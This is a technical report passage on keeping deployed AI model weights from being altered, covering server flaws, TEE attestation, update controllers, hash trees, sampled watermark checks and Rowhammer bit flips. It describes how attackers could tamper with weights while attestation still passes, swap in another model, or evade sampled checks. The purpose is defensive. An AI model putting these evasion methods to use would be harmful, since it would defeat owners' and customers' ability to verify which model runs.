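llama.cpp, a popular C/C++ program for running models on ordinary computers, had one of these flaws in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that an optional component for spreading a model over several machines skipped a size check in one unusual case. An attacker who could reach that component over the network could make it write to the wrong part of memory, which might crash the server or let the attacker run code. Build b12658 fixed the flaw. A memory-safe language would very probably have prevented it.

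A memory-safe language would have done little about the flaws in SGLang, because Python is already memory-safe in ordinary use. Those flaws came from opening files that can contain code, treating text as code and not requiring a key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the weight-broadcast flaw as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", a mistake a programmer can make in any language.

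vLLM has an optional front end written in Rust, a language designed for memory safety. The front end offers a control service, intended only for trusted programs, that can pause the server and update the weights. This service is another interface without authentication. Rust can stop the front end from accidentally corrupting memory, but an attacker with access to the port could still request an update.

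Memory safety strengthens the case for a small, separate update controller, because engineers can write and check a few thousand lines in a memory-safe language. Rewriting a whole inference server, its image decoders and its accelerator libraries would take much more work, and the result would still contain logic errors.

### Running the whole server in a TEE

It might seem natural to put the inference server, update function included, inside a trusted execution environment and consider the problem solved. But the flawed code would then be inside as well, and an attack could go as follows:

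1. The owner builds a protected virtual machine containing an inference server with an undiscovered flaw. Its measurement is *m*.
2. The owner adds *m* to the list of approved measurements. The machine attests, and the key service releases the key to the weights.
3. An attacker sends a request that exploits the flaw and runs code inside the protected virtual machine.
4. That code changes the weights in accelerator memory. The accelerator accepts the change because it arrives over the encrypted link from the approved virtual machine.
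5. A customer asks for a new attestation. The hardware signs a report containing *m*, and the customer's check passes.

The attestation correctly reports what the machine loaded at launch, including the flawed update function, which the owner approved with the rest of the measured code. The attacker's changes come after launch, so they don't affect the launch measurement, and the attacker doesn't need to forge anything.

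Attestation becomes more useful once someone discovers the flaw. The repaired server has a different measurement, so the owner can add that measurement to the approved list and remove *m*. A server still running the old version then fails the check and can't get the key again after a restart. This is better than relying on staff to remember which machines they have patched. But a server that already has the key can keep running until someone stops it, and the owner can't tell from the attestation whether an attacker used the flaw before it was discovered.

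A measurement can also help enforce the server's launch settings if the owner builds them into the measured image. Turning on vLLM's development mode then changes the measurement, and a customer can reject the new one. If the settings instead arrive from outside after launch, an employee could turn on development mode without changing the measurement.

An intrusion at NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference, shows that this weakness matters in practice. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers, then moved on to other systems. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that were on an older system outside the company's TEE.

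On 8 November, the attacker could have observed users' requests while the inference server was processing them, including requests in confidential mode. The server has to hold a request in readable form to answer it, so an attacker running code there can read it too. Such an attacker could ordinarily also change the model's weights, since the server can write to them. The incident was a breach of secrecy and is not evidence that anyone changed a model. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

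## Ways to separate updating from inference in hardware

Hardware designers can move permission to overwrite the weights from the inference server to a smaller system. Engineers have already faced much the same problem with firmware, the low-level software built into a computer's components.

### NIST's rule for firmware

The *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cover the BIOS, which is the first code that a PC's main processor runs. They require a way to verify BIOS updates and a separate mechanism that blocks every other change. The only exception is an optional update route that requires someone to be physically at the machine. A device that can write to memory without going through the main processor must not be able to change the BIOS. A microcontroller elsewhere on the board must not be able to change it either, unless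 the microcontroller is protected just as strongly.

NIST had good reason to ask for more than a signature check, because researchers it cites had bypassed the signed-update process on a then-modern PC. Part of the update package was unsigned, and a flaw let them run code from that part before the BIOS turned on its write protection.

NIST later extended its 2011 rule to disks, network cards, graphics processors and other components in the *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, drafted in 2017. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final version. The 2011 rule didn't cover the BIOS's configuration data. Under the 2017 draft, software can change important settings only through a controlled interface and with an administrator's permission. Locking a model's weights but not its system prompt would leave a gap similar to the one in the 2011 rule.

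These rules protect a GPU's firmware but not the model in its memory, so a GPU could satisfy all of them while one of its own programs overwrote the weights. The equivalent rule for a deployed model would be that only the update controller can write to the protected set. The following designs come progressively closer to that for the weights, although the isolated site is a partial exception.

| Design | Who can write the weights | What stops everyone else |
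|---|---|---|
| Two TEEs with different rights | The updating TEE | Memory permissions in the main processor |
| Weight memory that inference can only read | Whoever controls the permission | An operating system, a driver or the accelerator |
| Update controller on its own chip | The controller | A lock that the server cannot operate |
| Sealed device | Whoever may load the device | Fixed circuits and a tamper-resistant case |
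| Isolated site | Approved people and programs inside | Walls, restricted links and signed code |
| Weights fixed in silicon | Nobody, after manufacture | The chip's wiring |

### Two TEEs with different rights

The smallest change is to run the update code and the inference server in separate trusted execution environments (TEEs) and let only the update TEE write to the weights. A flaw in the server's image decoder then no longer gives an attacker write access.

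Existing processors can separate updating from inference for weights in main memory. AMD's SEV-SNP can divide a protected virtual machine into four privilege levels and give each level its own permissions for every page of memory. Code at the top level could load the weights, check their signatures and make the pages read-only for an inference server running at a lower level. NIST's draft allows this kind of logical separation for critical firmware, as well as physical separation on another processor. Logical separation is weaker because the update code and the server share a processor, and researchers keep finding flaws in processors' isolation.

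The approach works less well on an accelerator. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU takes commands from the protected virtual machine it is paired with. The inference server has to send such commands to run the model, and a program that can start computations on a GPU can generally also write to the GPU's memory. Moving the update code elsewhere therefore does little to prevent the server from changing the model if the server keeps its own connection to the GPU.

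If the updating TEE held the only connection and passed on the server's jobs, it would have to inspect every job for writes to the weights, which would make it large and slow.

### Weight memory that inference can only read

Thistle, which sells security software for small devices, describes a version of read-only weight memory for ordinary processors. A program inside Arm's TrustZone decrypts the weights, and a module in the operating system's kernel puts them in a buffer. Inference programs with a valid signature can read the buffer but not write to it. Thistle designed this to prevent theft, but it also stops a hijacked inference program from directly overwriting the weights. The kernel enforces this restriction, so anyone who controls the kernel can remove it. Thistle warns that a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check unless the owner has locked down the rest of the system.

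It is unclear whether any accelerator on sale prevents the programs it runs from overwriting model weights in memory. GPUs can mark areas of memory as read-only, but the driver normally controls those marks. The firewall in NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the host machine from accessing GPU memory but does not restrict programs already running on the GPU.

Two expert plans suggest that better protection is still some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable governments, finds gaps in current commercial accelerators and notes that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists an accelerator with a separate write-once store for weights among the things engineers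 still need to develop. Until a vendor demonstrates otherwise, owners should assume that programs on an accelerator can overwrite the model.

The draft SL5 standard would require accelerators to run only signed code, including the small routines that make up a model's computation. This would block an attacker's own code, but might not stop misuse of signed code. For example, inference needs routines that copy data between memory addresses, and an attacker who can choose the addresses could use one of these routines to overwrite weights.

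Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem with theft, which they call a composition attack. An attacker combines individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the model. Their draft suggests two defences, which are firmware that enforces an approved sequence of operations and large combined routines that engineers have checked in advance. For either defence to prevent tampering as well, engineers would have to show that no permitted sequence writes to the weights. Locking the memory itself seems simpler, because nobody would have to analyse the programs.

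Encrypting a model's weights protects them from theft but is no substitute for a lock on updates. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a unit that decrypts weights only as they enter an accelerator's on-chip memory. To show why small devices need this protection, the researchers recovered all the weights of three small networks from the memory of an NVIDIA Jetson board without exploiting any flaw.

But *Tessera* uses AES in counter mode, which hides data without detecting changes to it. The unit combines each piece of plain data *p* with a secret stream *s* to get the encrypted piece *c* = *p* ⊕ *s*, where ⊕ flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1. If someone changes *c* by *δ*, decryption gives

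(*c* ⊕ *δ*) ⊕ *s* = *p* ⊕ *δ*

If flipping a bit in the encrypted memory flips the same bit in the decrypted weight, an attacker who can write to that memory could flip the weight's sign without knowing its value.

A circuit can also check for altered weights as the accelerator reads them. *SANAI* (2026) uses a secret seed stored on the chip to derive short check codes, which it hides in the lowest bits of the weights. A checker monitors the path from weight memory to the arithmetic circuits. It can detect tampering by someone who doesn't know the seed, but it does not block the write or prevent theft.

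The researchers tested the design in simulation on a network with 140,384 bytes of weights, about 100,000 times smaller than a 14-gigabyte language model. Correcting bad weights without slowing the chip would have required a spare copy of all the weights, so after an alarm, a separate component with write access has to reload the correct ones.

### An update controller on its own chip

A separate controller has its own processor, memory and firmware, so code running in the inference server can't overwrite the update check. NIST's draft allows one device to verify updates for another in this way, provided that the verifying device meets all the requirements itself and the two communicate over a secure channel. The inference server can still download the update files, because the controller checks everything it receives and doesn't need to trust the device that delivers it.

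Suppose the company with the customer-service model wants to replace version 8 with version 9. In this hypothetical design, only the controller can operate the hardware lock on the accelerator's weight memory.

1. The server downloads version 9 and passes its signed manifest to the controller. The controller checks that three of the five signers approved it, that the approval hasn't expired, and that 9 is higher than the number in its monotonic counter.
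2. The controller pauses inference with a hardware signal, because a compromised server could ignore a software request.
3. It opens the weight memory for writing, but only through its own data channel.
4. The server sends the weights through that channel, and the controller hashes the bytes as it writes them.
5. The controller closes the memory and compares the hash with the one in the manifest. If they differ, it reloads version 8 before letting inference resume.
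6. It raises the counter from 8 to 9.
7. It signs an attestation containing the version number, the hash, the state of the lock and a fresh random number supplied by whoever requested the attestation.
8. It lets inference resume.

The controller has to hash the same bytes it writes. If it checked a file on the server's disk and then asked the server to send that file, a compromised server could send something different. Pausing inference also ensures that no user gets an answer from a partly updated model.

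A power cut shouldn't leave the system stuck. Accelerator memory loses its contents when the power fails, so the controller has to reload a model when power returns. It loads version 8 if the power failed before step 6, because the counter still reads 8, and version 9 if the power failed afterwards. The server must keep the old files until the counter has advanced.

Users get no answers during the copying. NIST's draft describes an alternative for firmware, in which a device loads the new version into a spare region, verifies it there and then switches to it. Doing this with a model would shorten the pause considerably, but the accelerator would need room for both versions.

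The procedure protects the weights against unauthorised change but does little to prevent theft. The server handles the weights in readable form unless the owner encrypts them for the controller, and programs that can read the weight memory may be able to copy the weights elsewhere.

### Four attacks on the controller

An attacker who takes over the inference process can't open the lock or forge the signatures, but they might not need to change the approved weights. They could load a different model into the accelerator's ordinary working memory and use it to answer users. The attestation would still correctly report that version 9 was in the locked memory.

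To prevent this, the accelerator would have to run only signed programs that take their weights from the locked region. Even then, the attacker could alter the system prompt before it reached the accelerator, or rewrite the answer afterwards. The controller therefore also needs to cover the rest of the protected set, and a trusted component has to assemble the prompt and return the answer.

An attacker who controls the operating system also controls the files, the network and the driver, so a lock that the driver operates would not protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the accelerator to set its own memory rules, which the host machine couldn't override even with full privileges. With such a lock, the attacker could still withhold version 10, send damaged files that the controller rejects, or shut down the service. Approvals that expire would limit how long the attacker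 could keep an old version in use.

Direct memory access lets network cards, drives and other devices read and write memory without involving the main processor. Servers usually restrict it with a hardware filter called an IOMMU, but the operating system or hypervisor configures the filter. Training clusters also commonly let network cards write straight into accelerator memory because this is faster. A lock on the model's weights therefore has to be inside the accelerator and apply to every write request, whether it comes from the bus, a neighbouring accelerator or one of the chip's own programs.

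A compromised controller could write any weights and then sign an attestation that they were the approved ones, which would defeat the whole design. Putting the controller on its own chip doesn't automatically make a compromise unlikely. Most servers already contain a separate chip, called a baseboard management controller, that has considerable power over the machine and lets administrators restart and repair it remotely.

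*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, explains that this chip works independently of the operating system and can apply firmware updates and control how the server starts. The draft cites flaws that leaked credentials, gave attackers full remote access or let them move from the chip to the main system. An update controller should be much simpler. For example, it doesn't need its own network connection, since the server can pass it the files.

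An owner could also require two controllers from different manufacturers to agree before the lock opens. The SL5 draft similarly requires data on encrypted links between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. If each controller had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.01%. But a fault in either controller would block updates.

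### Who may update the controller

The controller's firmware will probably contain mistakes, so somebody needs to be able to replace it. Anyone who can do so can also remove the signature check, which gives them more control over the model than any of its five signers has.

NIST's draft lets manufacturers either make the code that verifies updates permanent or allow changes to it only through a verified update. Permanent code is hard to attack, but the manufacturer can't fix it. A sensible compromise is a very small permanent part that checks signatures on the rest of the firmware. If someone broke the signature method in the permanent part, the owner would need a new chip. NIST also requires replaceable verification code to remain usable, or recoverable after a restart, if the power fails during an update.

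Manufacturers normally sign firmware, and the SL5 draft requires accelerators to reject any firmware that their manufacturer hasn't signed. This stops the cloud operator and the model owner's insiders from installing their own firmware. However, the manufacturer, or someone who stole its signing key, could install controller firmware that accepts any model.

NIST's draft distinguishes authentication, which shows that firmware came from its maker, from authorisation, which is permission to install it, usually given by the owner. The 2011 guidelines let an organisation add its own signature to the maker's and have the machine check both. They also recommend that several people jointly control the organisation's key. For an update controller, both signatures should be compulsory, and the owner's should require at least as many people as approving a new model does. The drawback is that an owner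 who loses those keys can't install security fixes either.

NIST's exception for people at the machine is harder to justify in a rented data centre. It lets someone repair corrupted firmware by, for example, pressing a button or moving a connector on the circuit board, but the people there work for the cloud provider. NIST acknowledges in its draft that rogue administrators could use this route. An owner who distrusts the provider might prefer a controller that doesn't allow such repairs, even if a corrupted chip then has to be replaced.

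### A sealed device

Someone with the right equipment and enough time alone with the machine can get past a lock inside a chip. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and does all the computation that uses them. The module ranked eighth for importance among the paper's priorities, which more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields helped choose and rank.

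The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or driver. Software outside it could use only a few functions, mainly to request inference, and fixed circuits would enforce that limit. The module's write-once weight store would be separate from the memory for requests, intermediate results and answers. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip attempted an invalid operation. Because the module would be simpler than an ordinary GPU, Gekker and colleagues think engineers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

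Gekker and colleagues mainly want to prevent theft of the weights, though they point out that an attacker could still train an imitation on the model's answers. Many of the same features would also protect against tampering. An attacker who took over the server outside the module could send requests to the module, but would have no command for writing weights.

"Write-once" can mean that nobody can ever refill the store, in which case every new model needs a new module. It can also mean that the owner can erase and refill the store. Whatever permits the erasure is then an update controller and needs the same rules about signatures and versions as any other. Someone could still change the tokenizer, chat template and system prompt unless the designers put them in the store too.

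Patching the module's own firmware raises a similar problem, because a patch can change the measurements that outside parties check. Gekker and colleagues want firmware patches to be possible without breaking attestation or leaving a gap in protection.

A full module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Part of the difficulty, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, is that much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, while AI chips use hundreds of watts. A case has to let out the heat that AI chips produce without giving an attacker a way in.

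A hardware case that detects intrusions could respond by erasing the model weights and keys. Attempted tampering would then cause an outage, which is usually better than an altered model. But a saboteur could also easily trigger the erasure to shut down the service.

### An isolated site

Physical security can protect accelerators that lack these features. In the SL5 draft, models that need the highest protection run in weight enclaves, which are small, separate networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave stays within one building. Staff must test and sign all code before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. Two people must approve sensitive operations, and if an operation involves the weights, at least one approver must have the highest clearance.

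The draft lists integrity as a goal, but its enclaves don't separate updating from inference. Training, fine-tuning and inference can all run in the same enclave because they all need the weights. A hijacked inference server there could be on the same network as programs that change models.

An owner could improve on this by training in one enclave and running the finished model in another that contains no training software. The draft forbids network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry each large update across on encrypted storage. That would be slow, but an attacker on the training side couldn't send a new model directly to the other enclave.

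One of the draft's main defences against theft, a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, does little against tampering. At a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, for example, sending out a 14-gigabyte model would take about 16 days, which gives guards time to notice. But the limit applies only to outgoing data, and even at the same speed, a harmful 4-megabyte adapter would take less than seven minutes to send in. Preventing tampering therefore has to rely on signed code and approvals.

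The SL5 design is for developing models and using them internally, so it wouldn't suit a public chatbot. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, proposes sites built specifically for answering requests. These would combine strict partitions, fixed software and data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND wants to protect the model's secrecy and integrity, and proposes mathematically verified protocols for communication between the partitions.

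A data diode's effect depends on its direction. An outgoing diode can send logs to staff without letting anyone send commands back through it. An incoming diode can deliver requests without leaking weights through the same link, but it also passes malicious requests, so the partitions must keep those from reaching anything that can change the model. Fixed software helps by leaving out general update functions, although this would presumably slow urgent corrections too.

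RAND says that a site with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access could be built now with proven technology, but it still calls for detailed designs and prototypes. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because these restrictions would make them impractical for many other uses.

### Weights fixed in silicon

A manufacturer can remove the update path for a model's base weights by building them into a chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes encoding a model in a chip's metal wiring and logic, mainly to save energy, since the chip would not have to fetch weights from memory for every piece of text. Li expects the device to use 1 to 3 watts, or 7 to 12 watts including the computer it works with.

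According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas already makes chips that each hold one model permanently. They produce about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU.

Both papers discuss the security benefits mainly in terms of theft. Li estimates that extracting a model would cost over $50,000, compared with $2,000 to copy it with software. That might deter a small competitor but is unlikely to deter a government. The wiring protects much better against changes to the model, because no program can rewrite it, whether the program runs in the inference server, the operating system or a controller. Someone could still replace the whole chip or send users' requests to a different one, so users would need a way to verify the chip's identity.

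The owner can't rewrite the wiring either. NIST's draft warns of this trade-off with permanent firmware, and models seem likely to need changes more often than firmware does. If a hard-wired customer-service model revealed other people's orders, the company would have to replace every chip or work around the flaw with a prompt, a filter or an adapter, all of which require part of the system to remain writable.

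Writable adapter memory can weaken the protection that fixed weights provide. Suppose a chip has a fixed weight matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and a small writable memory for a LoRA adapter. The adapter in effect adds the product *UV* to *W*, where *U* has *r* columns and *V* has *r* rows. Whoever writes *U* and *V* can make the chip behave as if its weight matrix were *W* + *UV*. If the memory allowed *r* to be as large as the smaller of *d* and *k*, *W* + *UV* could be any matrix of that size, and the fixed weights would offer no protection. Realistic adapters are far smaller, but even small ones can change a model's behaviour widely.

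The adapter memory therefore needs its own update controller, with signatures, a version counter and a lock. Protecting an adapter would be easier than protecting a whole model, since the controller might have to check only 4 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. The lock must prevent erasure as well as rewriting, because clearing the memory restores the original model. That is useful if an adapter is faulty, but if the adapter contained a safety fix, an attacker could undo the fix by filling the memory with zeros.

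## How to check which model is actually running

Customers can't see whether a company has locked its accelerators or divided its signing keys among five people. To confirm that the approved model is handling their requests, they need evidence for four claims.

| Claim | What can support it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right loader started | An ordinary attestation | A setting that nobody measured changes what the loader does |
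| It loaded the right weights | A hash of the weights in the attestation | The hash leaves out something important |
| The weights are unchanged now | Repeated hashing, or a check each time the accelerator reads them | Someone changes the weights between checks |
| This answer came from them | A signature from the attested program, or a repeat of the calculation | Another program writes or alters the answer |

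### The loader and the weights it loads

Ordinary attestation supports the claim about the loader, because the hardware hashes the loader's code at launch and signs the result. However, it covers only what the hardware hashed. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited WhatsApp's private AI system, stressed that incomplete measurements, such as those that leave out launch settings, are a source of flaws (cited in Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

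Tinfoil, a company that offers private inference, extends the launch measurement to cover a configuration file and a small program that runs first. That program enforces the settings in the file, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report.

Checking the weights requires a further measurement, because a generic loader has the same hash whichever model it loads. The loader can hash the weights and add the result to a hardware register that allows additions but not deletions. Each addition replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new entry, so an attacker who later takes over the loader can't erase the record of what it loaded.

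Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme can give two different models the same hash, even if nobody has broken the hash function. Suppose a company wants to hide its model's layout, so it hashes each layer separately, sorts the hashes and hashes the sorted list. Swapping two layers would probably ruin the model, but the final hash would stay the same. Hashing the weights before the server quantises them is also risky, because the hash doesn't cover the quantised weights that the accelerator uses.

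A model's owner can also get evidence about the weights by delivering them directly to an attested machine. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for phones and other small devices with Arm's CCA. This works like key release, except that the owner sends the whole model instead of a key. Before sending an update, the owner can ask for a fresh report on the machine's current state. The design aims to prevent theft and tampering. It gives the owner good evidence, but a user still has to trust the owner about which model it sent. Siby and colleagues ran a small image classifier this way in a simulator, but could not implement the attestation because the simulator lacked the necessary hardware module.

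### A seal that Apple devices check at boot

Checking a model once does not confirm that the same model is running later. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* for the models built into Apple's operating systems. They collected 1,137 models and related files from software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV. These models do jobs such as filtering text messages, predicting when to finish charging a battery and ranking widgets.

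Models that come with the operating system are stored on a read-only part of the disk. A cryptographic seal covers that whole part, and the device verifies the seal when it boots. Agyemang and colleagues found no later check on the weights when a program loads or uses a model. The seal protects models against change but not theft, and 368 of the 1,137 items contained unencrypted weights.

To test the gap, Agyemang and colleagues overwrote four weights (16 bytes) in a model that helps choose how a device presents suggestions. On 7 of 8 test inputs, the model's answer changed from grouping events to showing the most recent ones, and on the eighth it became a tie. A 64-byte edit to another model, which predicts whether someone will use a widget, reversed that model's answer on every test input. Both edited models loaded without warning. They measured the models' outputs directly and did not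 observe any of the device's features acting on the altered answers.

The edits required a jailbroken device, meaning one with Apple's restrictions removed, and the test used a virtual iPhone. On an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with full administrator rights could not have written to the sealed part of the disk. Restarting the virtual device restored the original models. Agyemang and colleagues argue that an attacker who controlled the boot process could make the edits permanent.

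Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports on other findings: a crash when loading a hand-gesture model, internal build codes in model files, and an internal storage path. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, saying that none crossed a security boundary. The researchers agreed that the crash was not a vulnerability. They never reported the missing check on weights, because exploiting it requires administrator rights, so Apple's replies don't cover it.

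They recommend hashing each model file when a program loads it, which would have caught both edits. This would stop an attacker who can alter only the model files, but one who controls the boot process could presumably also alter the code that does the hashing.

A fixed list of hashes also wouldn't work for models that the device itself retrains. Eleven of the files, which are copies of three models, have a setting that permits retraining. Agyemang and colleagues point out that a retrained weight file and a tampered one look alike. To tell them apart, a protected component would have to carry out or supervise the retraining and then sign the new hash.

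Research on models that run on phones and similar devices emphasises theft, as the rest of the field does. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on such models. About a quarter of the attack papers but half of the proposed defences concerned intellectual property, which includes model theft.

### Encryption and hash trees

Encrypting the weights would not have prevented changes to them, because altered encrypted data can decrypt to altered weights. Naskar, who designed the decryption unit in *Tessera*, calls this a "security-critical gap" and considers it the most important one to close before the design goes into production.

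Tessera links the encryption to each memory address, so encrypted data that an attacker moves to another address decrypts to nonsense. This helps against theft, but the accelerator would still use the nonsense as weights.

Naskar suggests attaching an authentication code to each 64-byte piece of data and protecting the codes with a hash tree. To build a simple hash tree, a program divides the weights into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

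*h*_parent = *H*(*h*_left ‖ *h*_right)

It repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. The root goes into protected hardware, while the weights and all the other hashes can stay in ordinary memory.

To check one block, the accelerator hashes it, combines the result with the stored hashes beside its path up the tree, and compares the final value with the root. An attacker who alters a block can recalculate every hash in ordinary memory but can't change the root, so the comparison fails. It also fails, for the same reason, if the attacker restores an old block and its old hashes.

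A 14-gigabyte model divided into 4-kilobyte blocks has about 3.4 million blocks and a tree with 22 levels above them. Checking one block requires 22 other hashes, totaling 704 bytes. The whole tree takes about 220 megabytes, but the protected hardware has to store only the 32-byte root. With 64-byte blocks, the lowest level of hashes alone would take 7 gigabytes.

The tree also works well with an update controller, which can finish each approved update by replacing the root. If the controller includes the root in its attestation, the attestation covers the weights the accelerator is reading now as well as those the loader read at launch. The circuit that checks the blocks has to be inside the accelerator, and it can't detect changes to the data after the check. Naskar leaves the full design and its timing for future work, and nobody has yet built Tessera in silicon.

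### Checking a sample of layers

If no circuit checks every read, the owner can recheck the weights periodically. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work in each check by testing only a random sample of the model's layers. The system is designed to stop resellers and others from replacing the language model that a manufacturer installed on a device, but it does not protect against theft of the weights.

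Before selling the device, the manufacturer slightly adjusts each layer of the model so that its response to a secret set of inputs contains a hidden watermark. By default, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the device starts a round of checks after every 100 tokens while the model is running. It picks several layers at random, copies them into protected memory, runs some of the secret inputs through them and reads their watermarks. If any watermark is wrong, the TEE blocks the model.

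Suppose the model has *M* layers, an attacker has altered *t* of them, and the TEE samples *k* layers in each round. The chance that the attacker escapes notice for *r* rounds is

*P* = [C(*M* − *t*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)]ʳ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that one sample contains no altered layers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the attacker alters 4 of 36 layers and the TEE samples 4. The attacker escapes one round with probability 61%, but ten rounds with probability only 0.7%.

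An attacker who alters a single layer is harder to catch. With 64 layers, one altered and four sampled, the fraction simplifies to 60/64, or 0.9375. After 50 rounds,

*P* = 0.9375⁵⁰ ≈ 0.04

The attacker therefore has about a 4% chance of going undetected while the model produces 5,000 tokens. The table shows how much this chance depends on the number of altered layers.

| Layers altered, out of 64 | Escapes 1 round | Escapes 10 rounds | Escapes 50 rounds |
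|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 52% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 77% | 7% | 0.0002% |

Hashing all 64 layers requires reading as much data as 16 of these rounds, and it would certainly reveal the altered layer. After 16 rounds of sampling, the attacker would still have a 36% chance of escaping detection. Sampling is therefore less efficient than hashing everything, at least against a change that stays in place, but it divides the work into small pieces and might catch a change early.

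The TEE could also cover all the layers in 16 rounds by shuffling them and checking the next four in each round. But an attacker who controlled the rest of the device could see which layers the TEE had already checked and alter those until the next shuffle. Checking two layers from the shuffled list and two at random in each round would make this riskier for the attacker.

The formula assumes that every altered layer fails its check, which is true of a hash but not necessarily of a watermark. Zhang and colleagues retrained four layers of a model, and then the whole model, and every retrained layer failed the watermark check. They did not test changing just a few weights, which might leave a layer's signature readable. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of 64 layers would take only 2 kilobytes and catch any change to a sampled layer.

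AttestLLM also assumes that the operating system is trustworthy and correctly reports which memory the model uses. An attacker who controlled the operating system might keep an untouched copy of the model for the checks and use a different model to answer users. Hashing the whole model has the same weakness if the inference server selects which bytes to hash.

### Linking an answer to the weights

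Even if the right weights are in memory, a given answer may not have come from them. In Siby and colleagues' design, requests and answers pass through ordinary memory, where the host can alter them. Gloria Z describes how the hypervisor could also start a second protected virtual machine with a different model while the first one keeps producing valid attestations.

Encryption can prevent both kinds of substitution. The user's software encrypts each request with the public key in the attestation. The host and the second virtual machine don't have the matching private key, so they can't read the request or send a valid reply. The attested program can also sign a record that the user can keep as evidence, containing hashes of the request, the answer and the weights. But an attacker who takes over the attested program, as happened to NEAR AI's inference server, could use its key to sign a false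 record.

Some checks require less trust in the program. A verifier can ask for a calculation that uses the claimed weights, with a deadline too short for the server to fetch them from elsewhere. Gloria Z suggests this to check whether a model is in an accelerator's memory. The check doesn't show that the server is using that model to answer users.

An auditor can also rerun a random sample of logged requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. If 1% of the logged answers came from another model, rerunning 300 requests would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. A sample that size would almost certainly miss an attacker who changed one answer in a million. The log has to record any random choices the server made, and the auditor has to allow for small rounding differences between chips.

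A zero-knowledge proof would give stronger evidence of which model produced each answer. It is a mathematical proof that someone did a particular calculation correctly, and it can keep the weights secret. However, Gloria Z notes that producing such proofs slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Weights can also change without any program writing to them. In an attack called Rowhammer, an attacker repeatedly accesses some memory cells, which disturbs the charge in neighbouring cells and flips their bits. The attacker doesn't replace a file or call an update function, so signature checks and version counters aren't triggered. A lock that blocks write commands to the weights wouldn't prevent the flips either.

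In 2025, *GPUHammer* demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker had to be able to run programs on the card but didn't need special equipment. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*, a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 1%. NVIDIA told customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so the memory can repair a single flipped bit.

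More attacks followed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers had tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that two of the April attacks required the computer's IOMMU filter to be off, but a third worked even with it on.

In August, Lin, Qu, Rajeev and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto defeated the error correction. Their paper, *GPUThor* (2026), describes attacks on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The attacker again needs only to run a program on the card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the researchers saw 387 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and two that it silently "repaired" to the wrong value. If a weight were changed this way, the model would be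 wrong and the error log wouldn't record the change.

The attack can also corrupt the tables that control access to GPU memory, giving the attacker's program permission to read and write all of it. The attacker could then steal the weights or deliberately rewrite them.

NVIDIA responded with a security notice that recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors, and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG (2026), a network that shares research computers, warned its members that neither error correction alone nor a new driver fully solves the problem. The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware. They planned to release their attack code on 15 November.

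Large models in data centres seem less exposed. The researchers found no bit flips in HBM, the memory used by chips such as the H100, or in the newer GDDR7. However, according to a report cited by The Next Web, the paper says the takeover could still work on the A100, an older data-centre chip. A workstation shared by several teams is a more likely target. Rehashing the weights would reveal any flipped bit still present, and reloading them from a signed file would correct it.

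### Physical attacks and stolen attestation keys

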